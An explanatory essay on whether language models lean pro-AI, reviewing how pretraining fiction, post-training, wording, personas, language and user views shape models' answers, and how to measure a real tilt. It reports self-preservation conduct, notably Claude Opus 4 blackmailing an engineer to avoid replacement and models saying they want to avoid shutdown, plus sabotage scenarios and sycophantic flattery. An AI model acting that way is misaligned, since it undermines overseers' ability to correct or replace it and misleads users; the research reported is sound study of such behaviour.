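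In a separate experiment, Tice and colleagues added classic novels to the training data, rewritten to include a kind AI. In their version of *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than short documents describing what an AI did in a particular situation and why. Tice and colleagues point out that much of a novel is scenery and plot, and that their small models may not have been able to apply lessons from Huck's adventures to a decision about sabotage. Hostile fiction may likewise influence models less than essays that spell out how an AI would scheme.

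The test was limited because the models chose between two written options and took no actions, and their post-training left out several methods that leading companies use. The situations in the invented documents also closely matched the article questions. The large improvement on the textbook questions shows that the model did not merely memorize the answers, but those questions pose the same kind of dilemma.

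### Anthropic blames stories for blackmail

The clearest case of a developer saying that stories shaped a model's conduct involves blackmail. In 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it learned that another AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model's only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail, so the test doesn't show how often it would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

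In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded behavior like the blackmail, or whether it was a bad side effect of training in other skills. They now favor a third explanation, that post-training failed to prepare Claude for such situations, so the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. They write that Claude "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

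In a post on X, Anthropic gave a slightly broader cause, internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company added that its post-training at the time made the behavior neither worse nor better. The Next Web (2026) points out that this explanation does not require the model to have goals of its own, since the test resembled a familiar plot about a cornered AI and the model continued it in the usual way.

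Kutasov and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways, including with a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in that scenario when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model had learned good conduct partly as a trait of Claude, and associated other AIs with worse conduct. However, it still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude.

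They also trained models on new stories in which an AI behaves well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on the stories and documents together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the gains from the constitution documents persisted through later training that rewarded harmless behavior.

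These results show that new text can improve a model's behavior, but not that old science fiction caused the problem, since the new text could help whatever the cause. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have to remove hostile stories from the pretraining text, train the model again and repeat the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues did something similar with much smaller models, but they removed almost all discussion of AI, not just hostile stories.

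Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction than Tice and colleagues. They used larger models, and they wrote their stories to show a character's reasons for acting well. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether showing the reasons matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work just as well.

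The blackmail results are a poor guide to what Claude says about AI in conversation. According to Kutasov and colleagues, almost all of Claude 4's training in good conduct used ordinary chats in which the model could not use software tools. That training had been enough for chat, but it did not carry over when the model acted on its own in the fictional company. Survey questions about AI are asked in a chat, where post-training influences the model most and old stories should influence it least.

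Even in chat, a model may describe Claude's views differently from its own. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, then asked them some questions in the form "what does Claude think?" and others in the form "what do you think?". The answers differed, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what its character is supposed to believe without always expressing those beliefs as its own.

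### How post-training changes the answers

Researchers can find out what post-training adds by giving the same questions to a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and to the assistant made from it. Perez and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), using test questions written by language models. They found that models with more training on human feedback were more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down. Such training also made models express stronger political views on some subjects.

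More recent comparisons gave different results. Post-training reduced misaligned choices in the model that Tice and colleagues trained on ordinary text, while Anthropic saw no effect on blackmail in Claude 4. The effect evidently depends on what post-training covers. Tice and colleagues took most of their safety examples from collections about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. They think this is why the model that behaved best before post-training behaved slightly worse afterward, since the examples taught it little about power-seeking or deception.

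None of this shows whether post-training makes a model warmer toward AI. A model could want to avoid shutdown without favoring AI in general. The 11 models that recommended AI and overestimated its salaries had all been through post-training, so those results can't separate its effects from those of pretraining. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could test attitudes directly by asking each version whether AI will benefit society, how much AI experts earn and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If the answers changed with the training text, that would suggest the text affects attitudes toward AI as well as conduct.

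Developers also write down how they want their assistants to approach such subjects. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic calls AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but also hopes it will help defeat diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. Anthropic tells Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally to keep its opinions on them to itself. The company also wants Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity that can differ from the AIs in stories.

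In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI similarly asks for an objective approach to subjects on which people disagree. In versions from 2025, it also asks the assistant to be "rationally optimistic" about technology and to share OpenAI's belief that AGI can benefit humanity, while recognizing the risks. Optimism and balance can conflict. If a user asks whether governments should ban superintelligent AI, a model could set out both sides evenly or stress the benefits that would be lost under a ban, and the second answer would lean pro-AI.

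Anthropic's document may influence Claude's answers quite directly, because Kutasov and colleagues trained models on text about the document and then applied their methods to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onward. If Claude now expresses concern about AI, it may have learned that concern from its developer rather than from science fiction, and it may have learned its hopes for medicine the same way.

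The same training examples can teach both warmth and caution toward AI. Kutasov and colleagues instructed Claude to think carefully about the role of AI in the world and to leave final decisions to humans, then had it respond to ethical dilemmas. They removed the instructions before training another copy of Claude on the responses. The AI in these responses is thoughtful and honest, which could teach a model to think well of AI. It also defers to people, which could teach the model to trust human judgment more than its own.

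Another set of training examples, in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas, similarly produced both good conduct and wariness of AI. A model trained on them refused to commit blackmail, reasoning that an AI willing to do so is "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down". A study that analyzed only the wording might count this answer as anti-AI, even though measuring only the conduct would make AI look trustworthy.

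Company documents can't easily explain every pattern, however. The models that gave such similar estimates of extinction risk came from 33 developers, which presumably did not all give their assistants the same instructions about AI. Shared pretraining text, including reports of expert surveys, is a simpler explanation. Another possible explanation is that developers train their models on text written by other companies' models.

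## How much does the answer change with wording, persona and the user's own views?

Training teaches a model several ways of writing about AI, and the prompt influences which one a user gets. Some changes to a prompt only make the model's lean stronger or weaker, while others reverse it. A model that is always more favorable toward AI than the public still leans pro-AI, even if the gap varies. If the lean reverses whenever someone rewords the question, it may be a product of the wording. Researchers have rarely varied prompts systematically in questions about AI, so most of the evidence comes from studies of political opinions.

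### Forced choices and open answers

Early studies of models' opinions mostly used questionnaires written for people. A popular one was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents mark each one "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

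Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of the 12 studies that had given models the Political Compass Test used prompts designed to make them pick an option. Without such prompts, four of the ten models they tried never picked one, and even the most compliant model didn't pick one for about a quarter of the statements. Two of the researchers read 100 of these unusable answers. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. It argued for both sides in 63 and refused to answer in only six.

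The researchers then tried to force an answer. They told the models to pick an option, then added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and finally that the user's grandmother would die. One version of Mistral 7B always complied, and the two GPT-4 models hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instruction but stopped complying once the threats began. A forced test therefore partly measures how a model responds to pressure. Röttger and colleagues argue that a side a model takes only when forced is poor evidence of its values.

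They also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for open answers, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. Each model mostly agreed with about a third of the statements in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed with them in open answers (19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral). No statement changed from disagreement to agreement.

Models might agree with a statement about AI on a form but disagree with it in an essay. The effect on their apparent lean would depend on the statement. In the essay, a model would look less favorable to AI if it stopped agreeing that AI will benefit society, and more favorable if it stopped agreeing that AI threatens humanity. These effects would largely cancel out in a questionnaire with equal numbers of statements for and against AI, but not in a poll with a single statement, such as the one on whether AI is likely to cause extinction.

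Changing the question format has reversed a result about AI at least once, when the models from 2024 favored people in trust ratings but algorithms in bets. The recommendation experiment used a forced format too, since it asked for five-item lists. In an open conversation, a model might mention AI first but then argue at length that the user should study something else.

### Paraphrase and option order

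Changing a single word can matter too. Röttger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B the Political Compass statements in ten nearly identical wordings, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5's economic score ranged at least from −1.5 to −3.2, where lower scores are further left. The models' positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, but both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under every wording.

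Answers to single statements were much less stable. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did on 14. A total score is steadier because such reversals partly cancel out. Similarly, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado (2024) as finding that models lean in the same political direction across questionnaires.

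The closest evidence on rewording comes from requests for recommendations, where models name AI more often when asked for the "best" field "right now". Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model's estimate of extinction risk, or its warmth toward AI, stays the same when the question is worded ten different ways.

The order of the options can do more damage, because a model that tends to pick the first one will seem to favor whatever the researcher put there. Suppose a model decides a share b of cases by choosing the first option and otherwise picks "AI will do more good than harm" with probability p. The statement's share of the answers is then

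b + (1 − b) × p when it comes first, and (1 − b) × p when it comes second.

Suppose a model picks the first option regardless of content 40% of the time (b = 0.4), and otherwise picks the option favorable to AI 40% of the time (p = 0.4). It then picks the favorable option 64% of the time when that option is listed first and 24% when it is listed second. The model leans slightly against AI, but a researcher who always listed the favorable option first would report a clear majority for it. Averaging the two orders gives 44%, which shows the correct direction but understates the lean.

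Some models released since 2023 also have these problems. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), whose results now include much newer models, excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models from an analysis because they refused too often, gave unstable answers or were swayed by the order of the options. Such exclusions are reasonable, but they leave a sample that is steadier than models in general.

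### Realistic writing requests

Many people ask chatbots to write something but few give them questionnaires, so Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the test in *IssueBench* from real requests. They derived 212 issues from the political messages among 1.77 million opening messages that users had sent to chatbots. They also turned users' requests for writing help into 3,916 templates, ranging from "write a blog about" to a request for a "very bad and chaotic rap".

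Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". The researchers combined these versions with 1,000 of the templates and collected five responses per prompt from each of eight models. One of the eight, Llama-3.1-70B, then sorted all the responses, including its own, into five classes from wholly favorable to wholly unfavorable, with a separate class for refusals.

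With neutral wording, each model took one stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues, though on many issues that stance was a balanced one. The models also closely resembled each other. The journal version, by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), extends the test to ten models and again finds very similar biases. Models show tendencies over many realistic requests that a single question could easily miss.

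IssueBench uses "AI regulation" as its running example, but the model it describes that always writes against regulation is hypothetical. It does report a result for "the societal impact of AI", one of the five issues on which GPT-4o-mini wrote neutral or balanced texts most consistently. The others were genetic engineering, abortion, social media and the two main American parties. GPT-4o-mini thus treated AI much as it treated other disputed subjects, including two other technologies.

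This is better evidence about ordinary use than a questionnaire, and it shows no lean in either direction. However, the wording of the issue may have encouraged balance, because an "impact" can be good or bad. By contrast, the issues on which GPT-4o-mini wrote most favorably included "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability", which already sound desirable. The models might have written more favorably about "the use of AI in medicine" and less favorably about "AI surveillance". But neutral wording doesn't guarantee balance. On "the ethics of the death penalty", the largest model from each family wrote opposing texts far more often than supporting ones, while Democratic voters were almost evenly split.

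Llama-3.1-70B, the model that sorted the essays, could also miss a small lean. If models generally treat mild optimism about AI as normal, it might classify a slightly favorable essay as neutral. The researchers checked it against 500 texts that people had classified, and it almost never confused favorable texts with unfavorable ones. But they did not report a separate check for AI topics, and a small lean would show up as a slight slant, which is the hardest kind to classify.

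IssueBench also offers a way to detect a lean that neutral requests don't reveal. Models usually wrote what users asked for. GPT-4o-mini's texts were consistently favorable on 167 of the 212 issues when they were framed positively, and consistently unfavorable on 197 when they were framed negatively. But the more favorably it wrote about an issue by default, the less often it produced a wholly unfavorable text on request, with a correlation of −0.65 across issues. A model that leans pro-AI should therefore add more caveats to an essay against AI than to one in favor. Anyone could test this by running the "AI regulation" prompts on a current model.

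*Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) compares templated prompts with prompts that a language model wrote after seeing real ones. Readers found the model-written prompts more realistic, and the two kinds gave systematically different estimates of the same model's stance. When the wording was neutral, templates exaggerated the lean in the direction suggested by the words inserted into them. The comparison covers only three policy issues and three geopolitical conflicts, none of them about AI, but it suggests that the phrase "the societal impact of AI" deserves as much scrutiny as the thousand templates it is inserted into.

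### "AI", "algorithm" or "superintelligence"

AI goes by many names, some of which refer to different things. In the 2024 trust ratings, describing the algorithm as a specialist or an "LLM agent" changed the size of the gap between human and algorithm but not its direction. The job-title swap by Trabelsi and colleagues also changed the size of the models' estimates, but a whole job title carries more information than the word "AI".

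The polls on extinction are weak evidence of a larger effect, since some models asked about superintelligent AI gave much higher figures than other models asked about "future AI advances". But the polls also used different models and answer formats. No published experiment seems to have asked the same models the same questions while changing only the term for AI.

Researchers running such an experiment would need to interpret a reversal carefully. A model's answers can favor chatbots and express fear of superintelligence without being inconsistent, because a chatbot that drafts emails and a machine far more capable than any person pose different risks. It would be more troubling if the answers favored "machine learning" in radiology but opposed "artificial intelligence" there, since both terms would describe the same software.

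### Language

Translation can reverse the direction of a political lean. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, adapted IssueBench to 60 issues, half concerning the United States and half China, which they drew from news coverage. Four models responded to the same writing requests in English and Chinese. Subtracting the share of unfavorable texts from the share of favorable ones gives these results, in percentage points:

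| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

Neutral texts were the largest group for every model in both languages. On Chinese issues, three of the four models wrote more critical texts than favorable ones in English, and the reverse in Chinese. On American issues, changing the language only strengthened each model's existing lean. "Favorable" means favorable to the issue, not the country, so a text condemning Chinese cyber-espionage counts as critical.

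The language of the prompt mattered slightly more overall than whether the developer was American or Chinese. It had especially strong effects on subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, which English and Chinese sources presumably describe very differently, and China's push for technological self-reliance, which is more a question of industrial policy than of AI.

Whether a model's view of AI would change if it were questioned in Chinese instead of English probably depends on how much writing about AI differs between the two languages. If Chinese sources are more hopeful, a model could be more hopeful in Chinese, and results from an English questionnaire would be misleading about how it answers Chinese users. Nobody seems to have tested this. Models from Chinese developers give slightly higher extinction estimates, but that shows an effect of where a model was made, not of the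 language it was answering in.

### Personas and fictional AIs

An assigned persona can completely reverse a model's answer, as it did when Tice and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 what a misaligned AI would choose. A model will probably criticize AI when playing a skeptical journalist and praise it when playing a startup founder. Such answers show that the model can follow a role, but they reveal little about the view it expresses without one.

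A role with no obvious connection to AI would be more informative. If a model recommended AI careers just as often when speaking as a nurse or a farmer, the tendency would not depend on the assistant persona. If the tendency disappeared, it might be specific to that persona. No published studies seem to vary personas this way for questions about AI.

Researchers can also remove the assistant persona by using a base model. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) argue that such a model is better understood as a role-player than as one person with fixed opinions. Its answer to a question about AI depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles. The assistants that Röttger and colleagues tested in early 2024 held firm on some statements and wavered on others, so the researchers placed them between a role-player and a single stable character.

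The paperclip test with Claude Opus 4 is another example, since its opening strongly suggested a villain. Asking for a story about AI has a similar effect even when the prompt contains no villain, because stories need conflict and a rogue machine provides it. Such a story is not necessarily evidence of how the model would describe real AI.

Probability makes the point more exact. How far a gloomy story should change anyone's mind depends on the ratio

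P(gloomy story | the model's default view is fearful) / P(gloomy story | it is not).

Suppose AI turns on people in 90% of the stories written by a model with a fearful default view of AI, and in 80% of those written by a model without one. Someone who thought a model equally likely to have or lack that view should, after reading one such story from it, raise the chance that it does from 50% to only 53%. Many more such stories from the same prompt would help only if the two rates really differed, and nobody knows whether they do.

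If a user asks for a children's book about a helpful robot, a cheerful story would be weak evidence that the model favors AI, because the request already determines the robot's character.

### The user's own views

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) calls it pervasive across leading models and cites research in which models changed their judgments when users disagreed. It also cites work that traces sycophancy to a model's later layers, where agreement with the user overrides learned facts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

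Sycophancy could push answers about AI in either direction. A chatbot might tell one user that leaving medical school to found an AI company was a thoughtful decision, and tell another the same about leaving an AI company over safety concerns. But if most people who ask chatbots about AI careers are already keen on AI, sycophancy would make the average answer favorable to AI even if the model had no lean of its own.

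A system can respond to users' views even if they don't state them. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Chen and Choi (2024) found that systems that look up information tend to favor sources that match the perspective in the query. Someone who asks "why is AI ruining education?" may therefore get different evidence than someone who asks how AI is improving it.

To separate the default lean from the effect of the user, a researcher could present the same question from different kinds of users. Let y be the model's rating of AI's benefits from 0 to 100, and let u be 1 for an enthusiast and −1 for a critic. If both users pull the answer equally hard,

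y = d + s × u,

where d is the default rating and s is the strength of the pull. If the model gives 75 to the enthusiast and 55 to the critic, d is 65 and s is 10. Both ratings are above the midpoint, so the user's views change only the size of the lean. If the critic instead gets 35, d is 55 and s is 20. The direction now depends on who is asking, even though the default is still slightly favorable. A third version of the prompt, with no hint of the user's opinion, would check whether the pull really is equal.

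No published study of current models seems to compare AI enthusiasts, critics and safety researchers in this way. The findings on sycophancy suggest that some shift is likely, but they don't provide a value for s, because affirming someone's conduct is different from revising an estimate of extinction risk.

It is also unclear which answer would count as agreeing with a safety researcher, who may expect great benefits as well as great danger. If a model raised its p(doom) from 10% to 20% for this user, it might be flattering them, or it might have inferred that they wanted a broad definition of doom. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* points out that researchers have not clearly distinguished sycophancy from tailoring an answer to the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites one standard, which counts a shift as sycophantic when the model moves further toward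 the user's belief than a rational reasoner would. By that standard, a model may be justified in changing its answer when the user offers new evidence, but not when the user merely sounds alarmed.

### What political research can show about AI

The political studies justify some caution about any single result on AI. They show that changing the format or a synonym can reverse a model's answer to one statement, and that translation can reverse its answers on a whole group of issues. A model's overall lean can also keep its direction while its size changes a great deal. Answers to questions about AI probably vary in at least some of these ways.

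We can't predict from these studies which way models lean on AI, or assume that the lean is as stable as their political leanings. Developers have an interest in how people see their product that they don't have in an issue like capital punishment. OpenAI, for example, has asked its assistant to be optimistic about technology. The assistant is also an AI, so a question about AI is partly a question about the assistant. These differences could make models' answers steadier on AI than on politics, or less steady.

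Even the similarity between models may depend on the test. In IssueBench, models from different developers gave almost interchangeable responses. In *MillStone* (2025), which tests models' positions on controversial issues and how arguments affect them, the largest gaps between pairs of models exceeded 80 percentage points, on subjects such as gun control and school uniforms. The two tests used different models, but the similarity in IssueBench is still not enough to infer that all chatbots would give the same verdict on a ban on superintelligence.

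### Does instability mean there is no lean?

A model's answers can vary with the prompt and still favor AI on average, so the instability in some of these results doesn't show that models have no attitude toward AI. Suppose a model's tilt toward AI averages 3 percentage points across all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 15. If the tilts follow a bell curve, about 42% of wordings will show a tilt against AI. A researcher who tries one wording learns almost nothing about the average, and one who tries two may well see the tilt reverse and conclude that no lean exists. The average over 100 independently chosen wordings would have a standard error of 1.5 points, small enough to make the 3-point tilt visible.

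A model that declines to take a side may still have a lean. *MillStone* lists 19 issues on which Claude Opus 4 took neither side in more than 30% of its answers. When the researchers gave it balanced arguments for both sides, it almost always took a side. A model that avoids taking sides on AI by default may likewise be following a rule about when to give an opinion, and may show a lean once the user supplies arguments.

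A neutral average can hide strong leanings in opposite directions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* scores models on nine groups of political issues, with 0 for the average strong Democrat and 1 for the average strong Republican. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.99 on guns and policing but −0.04 on immigration. Its unweighted average over the nine groups is 0.27, which looks moderate because it is close to the median voter's 0.30. Similarly, a model that overestimated both AI salaries and the risk of an AI catastrophe could look neutral on a combined score.

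The evidence therefore does not support the claim that no lean exists. Reversals are evidence against a single attitude toward AI that shows up in every format, language and role, but models could still tilt consistently on a particular kind of question. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about models' opinions to the settings tested. By that rule, a researcher can say that 11 models put AI first when asked for five promising options today, but needs further tests before saying that they favor AI.

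## How can a real tilt be told from a correct answer or a quirk of the test?

A model that speaks well of AI may be biased, may be right, or may be reacting to how the question was asked. To tell these apart, researchers need to define a tilt so that evidence could show a model doesn't have one.

### A general tilt, defined

Suppose researchers ask models to rate, from 0 to 100, how much good a technology will do over the next 20 years. They vary the subject s (AI or biotechnology), the wording w, the persona p and the language model m. Each score is then

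y(s,w,p,m) = μ + S(s) + W(w) + P(p) + M(m) + I(s,w,p,m) + e.

Here μ is the average of all the scores, and S, W, P and M are the amounts by which the subject, wording, persona and model raise or lower a score from that average. The term I covers interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, such as when a wording makes AI sound good but not biotechnology. The last term, e, is random variation between runs.

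The researchers then subtract the biotechnology score from the AI score under the same conditions:

D(w,p,m) = y(AI,w,p,m) − y(biotechnology,w,p,m).

W, P and M cancel, because a wording that favors every technology raises both scores equally. This leaves the difference between the subjects, the interactions that involve the subject, and noise. The general tilt, τ, is the average of D over all reasonable wordings, personas and models, and it is pro-AI if it is above zero.

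The numbers below are invented. They show the AI score minus the biotechnology score in two imaginary worlds, for two models, two personas and two wordings of the question ("how promising is it?" and "how far should society rely on it?").

| Model | Wording | Persona | World where the tilt survives | World where it vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Promising | Assistant | 12 | 12 |
| A | Promising | Nurse | 8 | 6 |
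| A | Rely on | Assistant | 6 | −4 |
| A | Rely on | Nurse | 2 | −10 |
| B | Promising | Assistant | 10 | 10 |
| B | Promising | Nurse | 6 | 4 |
| B | Rely on | Assistant | 4 | −6 |
| B | Rely on | Nurse | 0 | −12 |
| Average | | | 6 | 0 |

A researcher who used only the default assistant and the "promising" wording would get 12 and 10 in both worlds and would need the other rows to tell them apart. In the world where the tilt survives, changing the wording or persona shrinks AI's advantage but never reverses it, while in the world where the tilt vanishes, the wording alone determines whether AI comes out ahead.

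The average also depends on how often people use each wording. If 90% of real users ask which technologies are promising, the average answer in the second world is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8 = 6.4 points in favor of AI. Researchers therefore have to say which wordings they are averaging over and how they weight them. They can use equal weights to support a claim about a model's general attitude, but they need weights taken from real use to support one about its influence on the public.

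### Why more runs don't help

Even the 6 points in the first world would prove little, because they are the average of only two of the many ways to ask. The "promising" wording averages 9 and the "rely on" wording 3. Treating them as a random sample of wordings gives a 95% confidence interval from about −32 to 44. Asking each question a thousand times would not narrow the interval, because repetition removes only the random variation between runs.

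Real data can mislead in the same way. When Żatuchin tested whether models prefer their own prose to other models' prose, an analysis that treated every choice as separate evidence put the preference almost four standard errors above zero. An analysis that treated each pairing of a writing model and a choosing model as one data point found no significant preference (p = 0.14). Żatuchin considers the second analysis the right one, because results differed between pairings about four times as much as chance in the individual choices would explain. He calculates that in a future study with five models, raising the number of trials per pairing from 200 to 3,000 would increase the chance of detecting a 5-point preference from 66% to 85%. Using eight models with 200 trials per pairing would raise it as much.

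To calculate a confidence interval for how often AI appeared in the recommendation experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of models and of questions. They sensibly kept all five paraphrases of a question together, so the interval, from 69% to 81%, treats the 100 prompts as 20 questions.

### Control subjects

Biotechnology serves here as a control, a subject that shares some features with AI but not the feature being studied. Without a control, a high score for AI may only show that a model favors technology, growth or anything new.

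The choice of control determines which of these explanations a study can exclude. Biotechnology, like AI, is new and growing, and has investors, critics and catastrophe scenarios. Nuclear power is powerful and disputed but no longer new. Home care for the elderly is growing in many countries without depending much on new technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives AI 75, biotechnology 74, nuclear power 58 and home care 60. AI scores 11 points above the average of the three controls but only 1 point above biotechnology. That would be a preference for new technology, but a study with nuclear power as its only control would have reported a strong tilt toward AI.

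Models do seem to have preferences of this general kind. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to choose between tasks and then perform them. Across models, the choices favored work from technical occupations over work from real estate. This could easily look like a preference for AI in a study that compared AI careers with real estate careers. The comparison of AI degrees with other computing degrees avoids this problem, but few other studies of models' views on AI have such a close control.

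Subtraction works only if the two subjects deserve the same score, and AI may really be more promising than biotechnology, or less. On attitude questions, researchers can partly correct for this by asking people about both subjects too:

tilt = (model − people on AI) − (model − people on biotechnology).

In another invented example, a model rates AI 70 and biotechnology 75, while people rate them 50 and 60. The model is 20 points above people on AI and 15 points above them on biotechnology, so its tilt toward AI is 5 points, even though it rates biotechnology higher. The result still depends on which people the researchers ask.

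### Questions with and without a true answer

Researchers can check salaries and degree counts against records, but they can't check whether AI is good that way, because the answer depends on how much AI will do and on how someone weighs cures for diseases against lost jobs or lost privacy.

A p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, lies between the two. The catastrophe will either happen or not, but the outcome will be only weak evidence of who judged the risk well. A safe outcome by the deadline would favor a forecaster who said 5% over one who said 15% by odds of only 0.95 to 0.85, or about 1.12 to 1.

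Forecasts with short deadlines are far more useful, because researchers can score hundreds of them. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

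The Brier score can't show a tilt because squaring removes the direction of the error. To find the direction, researchers need to subtract the share of events that happened from the average forecast. Suppose a model gives 100 AI milestones an average probability of 60% and 100 biotechnology milestones an average of 50%, and 45 of each happen. It overestimates AI by 15 points and biotechnology by 5, so its tilt toward AI is 10 points. The questions should include some where "yes" is bad news for AI, such as whether an AI company will miss a revenue target. Otherwise a model that says "yes" too often will appear to favor AI.

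A model can also look anti-AI merely because it is out of date. If its training text ends a year before the question, it doesn't know about the latest systems and will probably expect too little of AI. Using a control subject such as nuclear power does not fully remove this error, because year-old information about nuclear power is much closer to the truth than year-old information about AI. To correct for this, researchers would have to give every model the same recent news about each subject.

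### How well do models forecast AI progress?

Models are reasonably good forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about real events and to find the answers several months later. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had a score of 0.149. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that models' accuracy depends on what the question is about, so these scores don't establish how well either model forecasts AI. No published study seems to have scored models on a large set of resolved questions about AI progress and a matching set about something else.

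The closest evidence concerns small steps in AI research. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs that learn from data to do jobs such as identifying dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. Half the changes were intended to improve the results and half to worsen them. Five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then predicted how much each change would alter the program's score, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual changes in score.

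Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, where 1 means that predictions and outcomes lie on a straight line and 0 means that they are unrelated. Kimi K3 did worst, with 69% and 0.13. When Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to each model's predictions, all five lines passed close to zero, so the models did not predict gains from changes that made no difference, as they would have if they overrated machine learning research across the board. The three models that had proposed the changes were no more optimistic about their own changes than the other models were.

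The lines were also too flat. A change that improved the score by 2 units led Claude Opus 5.5 to predict about 1.2 on average, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. This may be a quirk of the analysis. Nobody can foresee every surprise, so even an ideal forecaster with limited information will predict less extreme changes than the ones that occur. For a forecaster whose predictions are right on average, the slope of that line equals R². Claude Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61, which is higher than its R². Fitting the line the other way, with outcomes as a function of predictions, gives a slope of

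R² / slope = 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80.

When the model predicted a change of 1 unit, the real change averaged about 0.8. For the other four models, the figure was between 0.62 and 0.72. By this measure, the models overestimated the size of both losses and gains, so this error is not a tilt toward AI.

The experiment shows no sign of general optimism about AI research, but its scope is narrow. A model could judge changes to a dog-breed classifier realistically and still expect far too much of AI as an industry. The study also has no control task outside machine learning. Bansal and colleagues cite work in which models overestimated the effects found in social-science experiments, so models may misjudge effect sizes for reasons unrelated to AI.

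### Experts as a yardstick

Researchers often rely on expert opinion when the outcome isn't known yet, but expert opinion has a poor record on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed.

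A model that had forecast 33% for 2026 would have looked strongly pro-AI next to the experts, but it would have been more accurate. In earlier work, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

The size of the miss on programming is less certain. A reader pointed out in a comment that the relevant set has only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, a system that solves five could plausibly score anywhere from 15% to 58% on a larger set of similar ones. Experts also disagreed, and the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

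Survey methods can also distort the benchmark against which a model is judged. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects to a question that asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually pick each of several scenarios for AI. The institute reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. But a panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario gives the same answer whether 51% or 99% sure of that forecast, so the answer is not a probability. These figures are therefore not comparable with a model's probabilities.

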